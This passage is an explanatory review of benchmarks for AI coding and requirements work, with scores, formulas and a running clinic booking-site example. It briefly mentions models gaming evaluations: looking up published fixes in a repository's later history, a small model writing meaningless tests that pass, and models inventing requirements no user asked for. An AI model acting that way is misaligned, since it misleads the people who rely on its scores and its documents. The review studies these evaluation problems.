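One way to make strict tests fair is to give the model every detail the tests depend on. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. It starts with a working Python program and removes a feature. To do this, its software runs the program's tests, records which functions call which others, cuts out the functions that only the chosen feature uses, and checks that everything else still works. The prompt describes the missing feature and specifies the exact name, location, inputs and outputs of the code that the tests will call.

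For the clinic, a FeatureBench task would mean deleting online cancellation from a finished booking site and asking the model to put it back. The benchmark has 200 such tasks from 24 repositories. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of them and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5%, while Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Both models, now old, passed over 40% of the new feature's tests on average, so many of the failures were partly working features. FeatureBench tests larger pieces of programming than SWE-bench does, but the model has even less to find out about what to build, because the specification is already settled in the finished code.

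Other benchmarks keep the prompt short and make the grader more flexible. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The researchers work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. If a patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model can edit the test to match before it runs. That would have prevented correct solutions to the pylint task from failing.

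FrontierCode also grades whether a maintainer would accept the patch, because *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a review by the evaluation group METR, had found that maintainers would often reject patches that passed the tests. The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails a blocker scores zero. In one task, the model had to write a helper that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the helper could send the first line somewhere different from the rest.

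This objection seems fair, and the prompt asked for the helper to handle every warning. But the penalty is harsher than in a real project, where the maintainer would leave a comment and the developer would fix the problem in a few minutes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but they apply the figure to false positives in one place and to all grading errors in another, so it is hard to tell how much better FrontierCode is at accepting correct work.

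Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, goes further with short requests. Its 100 tasks come from real pull requests, but the instructions read like messages to a colleague. One 549-character prompt describes a database backlog that grows for hours until someone restarts the system. The model has to run the software and find the cause. Snorkel AI contrasts this prompt with one from SWE-Bench Pro that uses 5,888 characters for a different bug.

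For new features, Senior SWE-Bench uses a validation agent, a second coding agent that writes tests to suit each submitted solution. It follows an expert's recipe for which behaviour to check, and it can read the submitted code to find the function names. To calibrate the agent, Snorkel AI runs it three times on the reference solution and three times on the unchanged code, and keeps a task only if the reference passes every time and the unchanged code does not. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't show how often the agent accepts a patch that is nearly right or rejects an unusual one that works.

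### New tasks and the latest scores

Flexible grading doesn't address contamination. Models can also find a published fix online or in the repository's later history unless evaluators block access or disqualify such runs, as *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describe. Some benchmarks avoid tasks with published fixes. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 original tasks set in 91 repositories, and its developers wrote the tests from the task descriptions. By October 2026 its top scores were close, with four models between 71.4% and 72.3%.

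Those figures come from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026), another benchmark of original tasks. Engineers from Toptal, a freelance marketplace, wrote 100 change requests for codebases they knew well. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The engineers could make a task hard by relying on conventions that the model could discover in the repository, but not by withholding facts it couldn't find there.

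A patch can earn partial credit. The author divides the work into criteria whose weights add up to 1. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and cᵢ is the share of that criterion the patch meets, from 0 to 1, then

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

A failed blocker caps the score at a level below full credit, such as 0.60, and a failed gate sets it to zero. Gates cover things no maintainer would tolerate, such as changes to the project's existing tests. Suppose a patch for the clinic meets criteria worth 0.85 but allows cancellations after the deadline, and the author has made preventing this a blocker with a cap of 0.60. The patch scores 0.60 here but would score zero on FrontierCode.

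Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%, and the other four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%. The researchers had selected tasks that were difficult for leading models, so the models would probably score higher on everyday requests.

The treatment of unfinished runs, by contrast, favored Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced any run that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. A customer would count those runs as failures. Scoring them as zero would have lowered Opus 5.5's average by roughly three points and nearly eliminated its lead.

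The same two models lead the other recent benchmarks, but their scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. The FrontierCode figures come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder edition released in October.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Tasks that pass the tests | 71–72% | 71–72% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Average partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% |
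| Senior SWE-Bench | Runs that pass the tests | 61.8% | 60.0% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Weighted criteria, zero if a blocker fails | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Runs that pass the tests and the quality checks | 39.3% | 36.8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |

The tasks differ between benchmarks, so most of the rows are not directly comparable, but the two rows for ExpertCrowd-SWE describe the same runs. Opus 5.5 earned about two thirds of the available credit but finished everything in only about a quarter of its attempts. For the clinic, a cancellation feature that frees the slot but sends no confirmation might be a useful start for a developer, while a manager who can't program would have a feature that doesn't work properly.

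Results differ more between the benchmarks for the models behind the leaders. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third on DeepSWE, within a point of the top, but scored 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE and earned full credit in 3.0% of its runs there. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that differences in harness and scoring may account for some of this.

Graders for original tasks can also reject correct solutions, as in the pylint example. ExpertCrowd-SWE tested its graders on alternative correct solutions for 35 of its 100 tasks. Senior engineers reviewed the other 65 too, but without that test, a grader could still reject a good solution that its author hadn't thought of. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of the graders.

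### What a change request leaves out

All these benchmarks begin after somebody has decided what to work on. Tasks from merged pull requests are also biased, because they include only changes that the maintainers accepted. Some issues come from a misunderstanding, and others ask for something that would make the program worse for everyone else. In either case, a good developer would explain the existing behaviour or argue against the change, but would get no credit for that on a benchmark where every correct answer is a patch.

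The repository also supplies much of the design. A model that adds online cancellation can see how the site stores appointments and copy how it handles bookings. It doesn't have to choose the database or work out how the parts should fit together. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench reward models for following the project's existing conventions. That skill is useful on an established project, but it gives little evidence of whether a model could set good conventions for a new site.

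The most important things these tests leave out are needs like the forty-minute first visit, which only the clinic's staff know about. The model has nobody to ask, so to be fair, a task can depend only on facts in the request, the repository or general knowledge. ExpertCrowd-SWE makes this an explicit rule, which prevents another case like `get_annotation` but also excludes those needs.

These benchmarks also stop after one submission. Suppose the clinic asks for support for a second branch, and the model adds a yes-or-no field called `is_second_branch` to every appointment. The new feature could pass all its tests, but this design would make a third branch harder to add, and these benchmarks never request that change. FrontierCode's maintainers might foresee the problem and mark the patch down, but the benchmark doesn't test their prediction by asking the model to do the later work.

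## Separate tests of requirements, design and other stages

To test a single stage, such as the design of the clinic's booking site, evaluators can supply complete written requirements, including the forty-minute first visit, and grade only the design. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, reviewed 291 benchmarks and found only 25 for requirements and design, compared with 124 for coding assistance. Wang and colleagues also found few benchmarks for these early stages.

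### Requirements tasks and their scores

Most requirements tests give a model some existing text and compare its answers with those of people who labelled the same text.

| Task | A clinic example | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Classify requirements | Decide whether "Free slots load within two seconds" describes a function or a quality | Precision, recall and F1 |
| Detect ambiguity | Flag "When a patient phones a doctor, she confirms the time", where "she" could be either person | Precision, recall and F2 |
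| Detect conflict | Pair "Patients can cancel at any time" with "Bookings lock 24 hours ahead" | Precision, recall and F1 |
| Extract requirements | Find the request for text reminders in a patient's long complaint | Precision, recall and F1 |
| Write a specification | Turn notes from the reception desk into requirements | Ratings by people |
| Trace requirements | Find the code that enforces the cancellation deadline | Precision and recall, or the share of top results that are relevant |

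Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Suppose the clinic's specification contains 10 ambiguous sentences. One tool flags 12 sentences, of which 6 are ambiguous, so its precision P is 0.5 and its recall R is 0.6. Another flags 30 sentences and catches 9 of the 10, for a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9. Two formulas combine these numbers:

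F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The tool with 12 flags scores higher on F1 (0.55 to 0.45), while the tool with 30 flags scores higher on F2 (0.64 to 0.58). F2 gives more weight to recall, which suits ambiguity detection because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but a missed ambiguity may reach the code.

Some specifications are formal, which means a program called a verifier can check code against them. SpecGenBench, one of the benchmarks in the review, has 120 Java programs with hand-written formal specifications, and its scores include how many of a model's specifications pass the verifier. Verifiers can't check requirements written in ordinary English, so people usually have to read and rate them.

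### Seven models on five requirements tasks

*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, August 2026) compared models on several of these tasks. It tested five small open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini) on mobile app reviews. It tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on records from Rust, a programming language whose contributors publish their goals, their chat discussions and the GitHub issues that track the work.

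| Task | Models | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort reviews by the quality they mention, such as speed | Five small models | 1,278 reviews | F1 of 0.55 (Gemma 2) |
| Sort reviews into feature requests, bug reports and others | Five small models | 512 reviews | F1 of 0.74 (Llama 3) |
| Write a specification from reviews | Five small models | 90 reviews | 3.6 out of 5 (Llama 3 and Mistral) |
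| Find chat messages related to a goal or issue | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 | 9 Rust goals, 80,642 messages | 73% of the top five relevant for goals (both models), 91% for issues (GPT-5.5) |
| Explain why a message is related | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 | The links that people had confirmed | 4.35 out of 5 (GPT-5.5) |

The specifications were clearer than they were accurate. With their best prompts, Llama 3 and Mistral scored 5 for clarity but only 3 for fidelity, or how closely a specification follows what users wrote. Models sometimes added requirements that no review had mentioned. An invented requirement in fluent prose is a serious fault, because a developer who reads it later has little reason to doubt it. A single author rated all the specifications, so the exact scores are uncertain.

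Dąbrowski and colleagues conclude that performance depends strongly on the task. The results only partly support this. GPT-5.5 never classified reviews and the small models never traced links in the main study, so differences between those tasks could come from the models. Comparing the two classification tasks is fairer because the same five small models did both, but sorting by quality involved more categories. These models are also old, so their scores are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

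The tracing scores leave out recall because nobody had a complete list of the true links. For the clinic's second branch, a model could return five relevant messages, miss the one in which the doctors agreed to share rooms, and still score 100%.

### Old requirements and reconstructed ones

Companies treat their requirements as confidential, so researchers reuse a few public collections. PROMISE, from 2007, contains 255 requirements that describe functions and 370 that describe qualities, 625 in total from 15 projects. PURE, from 2017, contains 79 requirements documents from the web, totaling 34,268 sentences. Hu and colleagues warn that such collections may differ greatly from current industrial requirements. Both collections are also likely to be in models' training data, since they have been public for years.

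Some companies have allowed research on their documents, but this doesn't always give other researchers material for their own tests. Hu and colleagues' review includes a benchmark of conflicting requirements that uses a dataset belonging to IBM.

A newer approach is to reconstruct requirements from public code. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write requirements for 51 GitHub projects from their documentation and code. Claude Opus 4.8 then flagged 340 possible problems, which were reviewed by three people, each with about four years' development experience. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) used models to write requirements and design documents for 10,764 repositories.

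This solves the shortage of material but not the shortage of evidence about what clients wanted. If the clinic's finished site mistakenly gave every patient fifteen minutes, a model reading the code would write the requirement "Appointments last fifteen minutes", and a benchmark using that requirement would mark the correct answer wrong. Sas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the original stakeholders' intent from the code.

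### Five stages in DevBench

DevBench, later renamed DevEval, was an early attempt to test several stages of development on the same projects. In *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) had postgraduate students clean up the code, complete the tests and write the design documents for 22 small repositories. Each project starts from a detailed requirements document. GPT-4-Turbo's scores are out of date, but they show how differently the stages are graded.

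| Stage | What the model produces | How the benchmark grades it | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Diagrams and a plan of the files | A model judge compares them with GPT-3.5-Turbo's | Won 97.9% |
| Environment setup | A list of the libraries to install | Example programs must run | 41.7% |
| Implementation | The code | Hidden acceptance tests and unit tests | 7.1% and 8.0% |
| Acceptance testing | Tests of the whole program | The reference code must pass them | 29.2% |
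| Unit testing | Tests of individual parts | The reference code must pass them, plus coverage | 36.5% |

At each stage the model receives the students' work, regardless of what it produced at the previous stage. If it forgets a library during setup, its code still runs in an environment where that library is installed. A bad setup or design therefore can't lower the implementation score, which helps model developers see which stage is weak. But on a real project the library would still be missing. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that evaluators could instead pass the model's own output to the next stage, but their reported scores do not come from such runs.

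Another weakness of the two testing stages was that meaningless tests could score well. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small model, scored 20.5% on acceptance testing, well ahead of a larger model from the same family, because it wrote meaningless tests that ran without errors. For the clinic, a test that checks whether 1 equals 1 would pass on both the reference site and a site that double-booked every doctor.

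### Newer tests of setup and test writing

Later benchmarks of environment setup use many more projects. *EnvBench* (2025) gives a model a repository and asks for a script that installs everything the project needs. Its checks are quick because they don't run the project's own tests, but they miss problems that appear only when the program runs. For example, a script could install all the clinic site's libraries and still leave the site unable to reach its database.

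*EnvPilot* (2026) introduces a stricter benchmark of 112 tasks in nine programming languages, where the model must also get at least one of the project's test suites to run. Each task uses a fixed version of the repository so that results don't drift as the project changes. *MEnvAgent* (2026) also runs the projects and has 1,000 tasks from 200 repositories. All three benchmarks test whether a model can set up a working copy for developers. Releasing the clinic's site would also require moving the existing bookings onto a server without losing any, which none of the benchmarks test.

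In *From What to How*, He, Chen and Cao (2026) asked seven models to write acceptance tests for 30 small Java projects. The models' tests covered about as much of the code as human-written tests, which ran 80% of the lines on average. Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that the test would detect a wrong result. Running the tests on versions with deliberate faults would better show whether they catch errors. The models could also read the reference code while writing the tests, which is safe only when that code is correct.

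### Grading a design when many would work

Several designs could work for the clinic. One developer might store a length with every appointment, while another might keep a list of visit types and look up the length there. Hidden tests can't be used to compare the two designs as diagrams, because a diagram can't be run.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by testing knowledge. *SAKE* (2026) uses expert-written questions about software architecture, based on a textbook and a well-known book of design patterns. A good score would be encouraging, but the questions don't require the model to choose anything for a particular client. Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe architecture tasks as underspecified and hard to compare across models. Their *ArchBench* offers a shared platform for these tasks.

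Another approach compares the model's design with a reference but allows different names. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *OODEval*, did this for class diagrams, which show the kinds of things a program handles and how they relate. Their software measures the similarity between every class in the reference and every class in the model's diagram, then finds the pairing with the highest total. If the reference has n classes and sᵢ is the similarity of class i to its partner, or 0 if it has none, then

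class score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose the clinic's reference has the classes Patient, Doctor, Appointment and Branch, and the model's diagram has Client, Physician and Booking. If the three pairs score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the class score is 2.6/4, or 0.65. Omitting Branch lowers the class score by up to 0.25, but adding ten unnecessary classes would not lower it. The overall score combines the class score with a similar one for the relationships between classes.

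Xiao and colleagues checked their metric against instructors' grades for 940 undergraduate designs and found a correlation of 0.59. The metric accounts for about a third of the variation in grades, so it is useful for comparing averages over many designs but too weak to grade a single one. The best of the 29 models came close to the average undergraduate and fell well short of the best students. Those models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

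Two designs can look very similar but behave differently. He et al. describe a system for reviewing papers in which one user could be both an author and a reviewer. A model's code made authors and reviewers separate kinds of user, so nobody could be both. The same mistake at the clinic would stop a doctor from booking an appointment as a patient, even though every class in the diagram had a match.

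Li, Zhang and colleagues combined several checks in R2ABench, a benchmark of 68 projects. A program first checks whether the model's diagram can be drawn. GPT-5.4-mini then matches its components to those in the reference, allowing one component to correspond to several, and the software compares the connections between them. Finally, GPT-5.4-mini rates the design from 1 to 5 on completeness, faithfulness to the evidence, architectural sense, traceability and readability.

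The models found between 67% and 85% of the reference components, depending on the model and harness, but F1 for the connections never exceeded 0.18. The researchers examined 233 missing connections and judged that 28% could not be derived from the requirements, so a designer may need to ask questions even when the inputs are clean.

The judge also didn't always give higher ratings to designs that were closer to the reference. Qwen3-Coder in the OpenHands harness had the best score for connections. GPT-5 without an agent harness scored less than half as much, but the judge rated its designs higher than Qwen3-Coder's on everything except readability. GPT-5 may have produced good designs that differed from the reference, or the judge may have been wrong, so its ratings need to be compared with people's.

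### How far model judges agree with people

In R2ABench, the three reviewers also rated 272 designs without the judge's help. The judge's score was within one point of their consensus 73% of the time. This is a lenient measure on a five-point scale, because a judge that always gave 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

DevBench asked its judge, GPT-4-Turbo, only which of two designs was better. It presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 79% of comparisons for general design quality and 83% for faithfulness to the requirements. With ties included, agreement fell to 60% and 52%. GPT-4-Turbo also judged its own designs, so its 97.9% win rate may partly reflect a bias towards its own work.

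Comparisons with specialists are smaller. *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (2026) compares a model's ratings of 25 statements about two projects with those of two software architects. For *CIAO* (2026), 22 people rated model-written architecture documents for their own repositories, so they were well placed to spot false statements. Only two were software developers, and the rest were researchers and PhD students.

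### Whether a builder can use the documents

A design document is useful if it helps someone build the right program. He et al. gave models different amounts of design information and tested the code they wrote. With requirements alone, DeepSeek-R1 passed none of the projects in a single attempt. Adding a class diagram raised the pass rate to 3%, and adding a code skeleton, with every class and function named, raised it to 54%. Most of the failures without a skeleton came from missing or mismatched names, as with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench. The low scores therefore don't show that the diagrams were bad, although the models sometimes ignored names that the diagram gave them.

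Sas and colleagues tested the documents more directly by having a coding agent rebuild 29 Python libraries, either from a short statement of the library's purpose or from that statement plus model-written requirements and architecture. In both cases, the agent also received the names that the tests would call and 30% of the tests. With the extra documents, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 33.7% to 35.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The documents did bring the code's organisation closer to the original, with F1 rising from 0.54 to 0.63 on modules whose names the agent had not received.

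The documents might help a better agent more, since 69% of the runs used up their limit of 1,000 steps. But the experiment also casts doubt on the ratings. A model judge gave one model's documents 3.48 out of 5 and another's 3.02, yet the researchers found no significant difference between the libraries the agent built from them. The judge had been consistent when it rated the same documents three times, but that does not show that its scores predicted how useful the documents were.

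The judge also gave the two sets of documents only 3.0 and 2.4 for correctness, so the agent was probably working from some false statements. The experiment can't show how much harm those statements did, because the agent never received a corrected version of the documents.

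## Clarifying a vague request with a simulated user

A developer who doesn't know how long a first visit takes can ask the clinic's manager. To test whether a model would ask, evaluators need a client who can take part in thousands of conversations and answer every model comparably. Few real managers would agree to that, so researchers usually rely on user simulators.

### How the test works

If evaluators used the clinic as a task, they would start with a full requirement document, including the forty-minute first visit and the doctor who works only on Tuesdays. They would hide it from the model under test and give the model only a short request, "We need a website where patients can book appointments." The model could then ask questions, which the user simulator would answer from the hidden document. The model would learn about the forty minutes only if it asked how long visits last.

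When the model judges that it has enough information, or reaches the question limit, it writes its own requirements document. A model judge compares this document with the hidden one. In some studies, a coding agent also builds the software from the model's document, and the evaluators grade the result.

The quality of the hidden document depends on its source, though, and a simulator that behaves unlike any real client could make a model look better or worse than it is.

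### Questions about short problems

Researchers first tried this on single functions. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had a model write several programs for the same request and ran them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the request probably has more than one reading, and the model asks the user about the difference. If the request is to sort a list, for instance, some programs might put the smallest item first and others the largest. The user's answers go into the request before the model writes its final program.

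This method detects a choice only when the model's own attempts disagree on it. If every attempt gave all the clinic's patients fifteen minutes, the outputs would match and the model wouldn't ask any questions.

Ten people answered questions about the 140 MBPP problems that the method had flagged. With their answers, GPT-4's pass@1 on the full set of 427 problems rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. When a language model answered instead, it rose to 78.69%. These close results are weak evidence that a simulator can replace a client, because the people and the simulator had both seen test cases with the expected outputs, and the clinic's manager has no test cases.

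*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records exactly what is missing from each request. Two PhD students deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems, 690 details in all, and wrote the question that would recover each one. When the model being tested asks a question, GPT-4o decides whether it matches one of these. If it does, the tested model receives the deleted text. Otherwise, it receives a standard reply that nothing is ambiguous on that point.

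One of the scores, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), rewards models for asking the right questions early:

TKQR = (h₁/log₂2 + h₂/log₂3 + … + hₙ/log₂(n+1)) / (1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + … + 1/log₂(m+1))

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i recovers a new detail and 0 otherwise, n is the number of questions asked, and m is the smaller of n and the number of missing details. Suppose a problem lacks two details, and a model asks one useless question and then two good ones. Its score is (0 + 0.63 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.69. Oddly, a model that asks one good question and stops scores a perfect 1, even if two other details are still missing.

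The models still scored poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best TKQR, at 0.30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per task, though the tasks called for about 1.65. When a problem lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Pass@1 was 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than on the complete problems. These models are now old, and newer ones may ask more often.

Some of the failures did not call for a question. In one published example, a stack starts with 100 cards, and the program must handle up to 100 instructions that each add or remove a card. Fang and colleagues deleted the sentence stating that the stack always has a card to remove. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. The deleted sentence follows from the numbers still in the problem, so the model had misread the problem. In another example, they deleted a worked case of a shortest palindrome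 but kept the instruction to find one. A model that correctly asks no question in these cases still loses credit for it.

Needless questions also waste the clinic manager's time. ClarifyCodeBench includes 80 complete problems, and *CONTRA* (2026), which tests a method for choosing questions, counts every question about them as a false alarm.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) raises the more basic objection that hidden tests settle each open choice before anyone consults a person. It instead gives each task two reference programs that make the choice differently, and accepts both. For the clinic, one program might double-book to make up for missed visits and the other might not. Either is fine as long as the clinic decides, so the evaluation should measure whether the model noticed that there was a decision to make.

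### Interviews about websites

There is far more to ask about a website than about a contest problem. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 101 website descriptions from WebGen-Bench, an existing benchmark. Three PhD students rewrote each description as a complete list of requirements, then wrote a short request that kept the main functions and left out the details. This left 632 hidden requirements, about six per website, covering how users interact with the site, what it displays and how it looks. The model asks one question at a time, for up to 20 turns.

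DeepSeek V3.2 found the most hidden requirements, at 32%. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns but found only 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and found 8%. No model found more than about 1% of the requirements on visual style. A human designer would probably ask about colours and layout in the first few minutes, so the models seem to miss these requirements more out of habit than because they are hard to find.

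The results also show why TKQR is hard to interpret by itself. When the models could reason before each question, TKQR rose for all seven, but the share of requirements found fell for four of them. DeepSeek V3.2 asked half as many questions and found 19% of the requirements instead of 32%, yet its TKQR rose from 0.35 to 0.41. In the clinic example, such an interviewer would get to the point quickly but stop before hearing about the forty minutes.

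Jin and colleagues checked their simulator against 33 interviews with people about either a salon that wanted appointment booking and staff scheduling or a chain of ski resorts. They replayed the interviewers' questions to the simulator and compared when it and the person revealed requirements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73. The simulator revealed a requirement too early in 8% of cases and withheld one in 13%.

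The salon example is very similar to the clinic one, so this is useful evidence. But the researchers had told the simulator whether each question was relevant, which is much of the information it needs to decide whether to reveal anything. They also replayed a fixed list of questions, so they couldn't see whether the simulator's answers would have changed what an interviewer asked next.

### A document of 193 requirements behind a short request

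ReqClarifyBench, released in October 2026, extends the design to include writing the code. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, describe it as the first clarification benchmark for whole repositories, although in July *ICAE-Bench* (2026) had already combined clarification with building repositories from scratch. Its 341 tasks come from three earlier benchmarks and consist of 140 games, 100 small apps and 101 websites, with the websites again taken from WebGen-Bench.

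For each task, a language model combined the available material, such as the project description, grading rubric, reference code and test cases, into one hidden requirement document and noted the evidence for every requirement. It then reduced the document to a short request. Two of the researchers checked each document for correctness, ambiguity, completeness and consistency, and had the model redo any requirement that failed. The average request is 13 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the document behind it contains 193 atomic requirements.

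Two of the scores are about the model's questions. The effective question rate is the share of questions that clarify at least one requirement, and the other score is the average number of requirements clarified per question. Suppose a model asks the clinic's manager four questions, and the answers clarify 3, 0, 1 and 0 requirements. Two questions were effective, so the rate is 0.5, and the average is 4/4, or 1.

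Another score, requirement alignment, concerns the finished document. The judge marks each hidden requirement as covered, omitted or violated, and

alignment = (covered − violated) / total

If the clinic's hidden document had ten requirements, and the model's document covered six, omitted three and violated one by allowing cancellations until midnight, the alignment would be (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5. A document that covered five and omitted five would also score 0.5. The clinic might well prefer the second document, since a gap is easier to notice than a wrong requirement.

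Alignment also doesn't measure anything in the model's document that the hidden document doesn't mention. Dąbrowski and colleagues found that models sometimes invent requirements, and here an invented requirement lowers the score only if it contradicts a hidden one. A long document full of plausible guesses could therefore score well.

### Three kinds of client

ReqClarifyBench simulates three user personas, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues based on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. The figures below are averages over six models.

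| Persona | A possible answer to "How long is a visit?" | Effective question rate | Requirements clarified per question | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert nitpicker | "Forty minutes for new patients, fifteen for the rest." | 0.448 | 2.384 | 0.609 |
| Vague requester | "Oh, the usual." | 0.177 | 0.549 | 0.433 |
| Mind changer | "Fifteen minutes. No, wait, new patients need forty." | 0.208 | 0.610 | 0.439 |

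Models differed in how long they questioned a client who offered little information. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague requester. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with every type of client. Stopping that early is risky with a mind changer, because new requirements often came out only after several rounds.

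Chen, Zhong and colleagues treat the lower scores with difficult clients as a weakness of the models. But part of the drop is unavoidable, because even an excellent interviewer would learn less from someone who answers "the usual". Without scores for human interviewers facing the same simulated clients, it's hard to know how much of the drop better questions could recover. For the mind changer, the scoring is fair only if the client's final answers agree with the hidden document, which stays fixed.

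To check the personas, two annotators read 180 conversations without being told which persona the simulator was playing, and they identified it correctly 95.8% of the time. The three personas are therefore easy to tell apart, but this doesn't show that real clients with vague requests talk like the simulated one. The recordings come from people who already use coding agents, and the clinic's manager may not resemble any of them.

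### Asking good questions and writing a good document

The models that got the most from each question wrote the worst documents.

| Model | Effective question rate | Requirements clarified per question | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.196 | 0.650 | 0.727 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 1.007 | 0.577 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.266 | 1.039 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.270 | 1.052 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.334 | 1.702 | 0.357 |
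| Qwen3-235B | 0.323 | 1.639 | 0.282 |

Apart from the last two rows, ranking the models by requirements clarified per question gives the exact reverse of their ranking by alignment. Chen, Zhong and colleagues conclude that asking and writing are separate skills, and that a model also has to understand and combine information from several turns. This is plausible, but the scoring method probably explains some of the pattern. An average per question favours a model that asks a few broad questions and stops. GPT-5.6 Sol's long conversations with vague clients pulled its average down, even if the later questions turned up something useful.

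Guessing also seems to matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest alignment of the six even when it wrote the document without asking any questions. With the expert persona, it clarified 1.4 requirements per question over two or three rounds. At one question per round, that is about four of the 193 requirements in a typical task, yet its documents scored 0.842, which means covering more than 160. Unless it asked several questions per round or the answers contained more than the judge counted, most of the document must have come from good guesses about what such software usually includes.

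Guessing requirements correctly is useful. A developer who has built ten booking sites also knows without asking that patients will want a confirmation. But it is hard to guess that a first visit takes forty minutes, and one requirement like that has little effect on a score averaged over 193 requirements.

Asking questions helped overall. Across the six models, average alignment rose from 0.212 for documents written straight from the request to 0.494 for documents written after a conversation, and every model improved. A simpler measure of similarity between the hidden and generated documents rose only from 0.664 to 0.712. These documents discuss the same kind of software in similar language, so they look alike even when the details differ.

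Chen, Zhong and colleagues also ran two of the models inside coding-agent harnesses, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Both models asked more effective questions in the harnesses but wrote worse requirements documents. With the expert persona, alignment fell by 15.2% for the Claude model and 24.0% for the GPT model. The researchers suggest having the model write the requirements without the harness, then using the harness for coding. That seems worth trying, but the experiment doesn't show that the worse documents led to worse software. A coding harness may encourage short documents, which would lower alignment even if most of the missing details were ones the coding agent could fill in itself.

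### Whether clarification led to better software

In the last experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code in the Codex harness from three inputs: the bare request, a document it had written from the request alone, and a document it had written after questioning the simulated user. The software was graded on how it behaved when it ran, using the original benchmarks' methods.

| Software | Bare request | Unaided document | Clarified document |
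|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

The unaided document improved every score, even though it contains nothing from the client. Writing out a plan apparently led the model to build more of what the graders looked for. The benefit of the conversation is therefore the difference between the last two columns, which is 0.145 for games, 0.400 for small apps and 0.275 for websites. For games, most of the total gain came from the unaided document.

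Those are large gains, but the hidden documents came partly from the grading material, so the conversation could reveal part of the rubric. Suppose the rubric for the clinic's website included "The confirmation page shows the doctor's name". A language model would have turned this into a hidden requirement. If the model under test then asked what the confirmation page should show, the simulator would mention the doctor's name, the coding agent would add it, and the grader would award the point.

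This isn't exactly cheating, since acceptance tests on a real project should check what the client asked for, and a developer who asks good questions should pass more of them. But ReqClarifyBench derives the client's needs partly from the tests, which is the reverse of how a real project works. The manager may not care whether the page shows the doctor's name but cares very much about the forty minutes, which no rubric would include unless somebody had already asked. The experiment is good evidence that a model can get information from a simulated client and use it to write working code, but much weaker evidence of how much more a real client would like the result.

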